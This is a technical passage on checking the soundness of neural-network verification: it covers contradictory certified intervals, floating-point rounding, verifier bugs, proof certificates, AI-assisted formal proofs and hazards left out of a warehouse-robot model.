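Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with a statistical method, simulation-based calibration, on the related task of detecting errors in a sampling algorithm. Simulation-based calibration draws parameters from the prior, generates data from them and checks whether the algorithm's samples are spread correctly around the original parameters. On the lost-pedestrian program, GuBPI exposed the error in 84 minutes, while calibration was still inconclusive after 32 hours and would have taken more than 300 hours for a reliable run. On a two-dimensional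 mixture of Gaussians, calibration took 1.5 hours and GuBPI took four, and calibration's advantage grows in higher dimensions.

Statistical methods can also use real data. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) considers programs that call image classifiers, and uses labelled images to set the confidence threshold at which a classifier reports a person. If a program calls the classifier up to ten times and may fail on 5% of its inputs, each call is allowed an error rate of 0.5%. This method needs no generator and no bounds on the network, but its guarantee holds only at some confidence level and only for images like those in the data.

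### Certified intervals that contradict each other

Two sound intervals for the same probability must overlap. In the comparison between GuBPI and the earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and others, four of the 18 pairs did not:

| Program and query | Earlier tool | GuBPI |
|---|---|---|
| ex-book-s, query 1 | 0.6633–0.7234 | 0.7417–0.7418 |
| ex-book-s, query 2 | 0.3365–0.3848 | 0.4137–0.4138 |
| ex-ckd-epi-s, query 1 | 0.5515–0.5632 | 0.0003–0.0004 |
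| ex-ckd-epi-s, query 2 | 0.3019–0.3149 | 0.0003–0.0004 |

Beutner and colleagues mark the last three as contradictory. They report that a million-sample simulation agreed with GuBPI's bounds and violated the earlier tool's. For the third query, a simulation of that size should produce about 350 hits if GuBPI's bounds are correct and more than 550,000 if the earlier tool's are.

The simulation can't confirm GuBPI's last digit, though. For the second query, the standard error of a million-sample estimate is about 0.0005, five times the width of GuBPI's interval. Stronger support for GuBPI is that its results agreed with those of the exact solver PSI on 12 programs with finitely many outcomes.

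### Rounding errors

Rounding can affect the sum of the probabilities, the verifier's bounds and the deployed network itself.

Boetius and colleagues say their bounds hold "with absolute certainty", although, as mentioned earlier, they don't account for rounding in their sums. In double precision this hardly matters, since adding a million probabilities causes an error of at most about 10⁻¹⁰. In single precision, subtracting a safe box's probability from an upper bound still close to 1 can cause an error of 3 × 10⁻⁸, and these errors can add up because an analysis may subtract millions of boxes. Adding the probabilities of the harmful and undecided boxes directly, and rounding up, avoids the problem.

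Bounds are harder to check for the deployed network because it rounds its arithmetic, while most proofs assume exact real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs on which a real network violated robustness claims that a verifier had proved. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In single precision, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1.

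In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that work normally in one computing environment and misclassify almost everything in another. They tested ten verifier configurations, and each missed at least two of the four kinds of hidden behaviour. They note that bound propagation is sound for a deployment with a fixed order of operations if it follows the same order, precision and rounding rules, but they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem.

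Even a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic can be wrong about the deployed network, because the deployed network rounds. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested such a certifier on three ordinary image classifiers and found false certificates only for input changes of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3, a search found none. But when Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search found counterexamples to 0.25% to 7.9% of the certificates at those sizes, while test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Rounding is therefore a much bigger concern if the reviewer doesn't trust whoever supplied the weights.

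To account for rounding, Murray bounds how far it can move the outputs and requires a correspondingly larger margin. This reduced the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, but using measurements from a double-precision run of the network raised it to 33.0%.

The same approach works for a harm probability. If rounding can change the robot's stopping distance by at most 0.001 metres, the analyst moves the harm threshold by that much. With the density assumed in the ledger, this adds only 0.01 in a million to the bound.

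### Bugs in verifiers

A sound algorithm can still have an unsound implementation. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to have 206 counterexamples that standard attacks could not find. Three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, wrongly verified properties that these counterexamples violate.

The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library both use to compute bounds. It mishandled average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of values with its average, when the patches overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have fixed the bug. Boetius and colleagues refer readers to auto_LiRPA for the kinds of network their algorithm accepts. The bug doesn't affect their ACAS Xu results, because those networks have no pooling layers. But it shows why two tools that share a library are not independent checks.

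Competition results also depend on what counts as a counterexample. In the 2025 competition, some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. With the tolerance, 433 proofs changed from correct to incorrect. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, which relies on searching for extremes. The other 51 came from four tools, which did not include the winner, α,β-CROWN.

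### Proof certificates and small checkers

Fully verifying a large, optimised verifier is usually impractical. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the alternative of having the verifier output a proof and verifying only the much simpler program that checks it.

Such a certificate contains a tree of the cases the verifier considered, with a short proof for each final case. On the sensor square where both readings lie between 0 and 0.5, one case is $x_1 \ge x_2$. Harm would then require $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.75$, but adding the limits $x_1 \le 0.5$ and $-x_2 \le 0$ gives $x_1 - x_2 \le 0.5$. The certificate only has to list the multiplier for each inequality, here all 1, in what is called a Farkas vector. The other case is symmetric. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that real certificates also contain lemmas that tighten the limits on individual neurons.

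Checking a Farkas vector takes only multiplication and addition. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. But a proof may have a great many cases to check. A single input is enough to disprove a property, but *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open problem.

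The checker has to be trustworthy too. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the underlying mathematics there (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), uses exact arithmetic and lets users skip some checks to save time. *TorchLean* (2026) checks certificates in Lean, but rebuilding the whole α,β-CROWN search there is still in progress.

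These certificates cover only individual verdicts, rather than probabilities. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that solvers with probabilistic guarantees still lack certificates and will need formalised probability theory. The missing part looks manageable for box splitting. The record of the splits proves that the boxes cover the input space without overlapping. The checker then needs a certificate for each safe box and an upper limit on the total probability of the others. If a certificate fails, the checker can count that box as undecided, which loosens the upper bound but keeps it sound.

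### Whether AI makes the proofs cheaper

AI has greatly reduced the effort that some formal proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), but nobody has to read them all, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an ideal task for language models because a hallucinated proof fails the check.

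The same approach could reduce the effort of verifying a certificate checker or the code that adds up probabilities, which someone has to do only once. It wouldn't reduce the number of boxes, so each new bound would take as much computation as before. The properties to be proved also differ. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that rule out crashes and similar failures for inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment. Not crashing means much the same for every library, whereas each harm probability needs its own program, distribution and harm condition.

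Murray's certifier is a closer precedent. Murray used generative AI throughout the project, including to write machine-checked proofs of the theory. But the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, which Murray tested against an earlier verified certifier. For now, a reviewer may find a machine-checked proof of the theorem but not of the software that computed the bound.

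### What no check of the computation covers

The warehouse robot could still be dangerous even if its bound passes every check on the calculation. If the program never samples a person stepping out from behind a shelf, it gives that event a probability of zero. If harm is defined as stopping too close to a person, the bound doesn't count a load that falls on someone during sudden braking. A tighter bound or a second verifier wouldn't expose either omission, because both would rely on the same program and the same definition of harm.

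Reviewers have to look for such omissions outside the calculation. They can ask warehouse staff how people get hurt, and compare the program's predictions with records of common events, such as how often the robot stops within a metre of someone. Agreement on common events doesn't establish the rate of rare ones. The $3/n$ rule also applies to real trips, so about three million trips without harm would support the company's figure at 95% confidence. Those trips would include hazards that nobody thought to put in the program, but the result would apply only to warehouses and working conditions like those in the trial.
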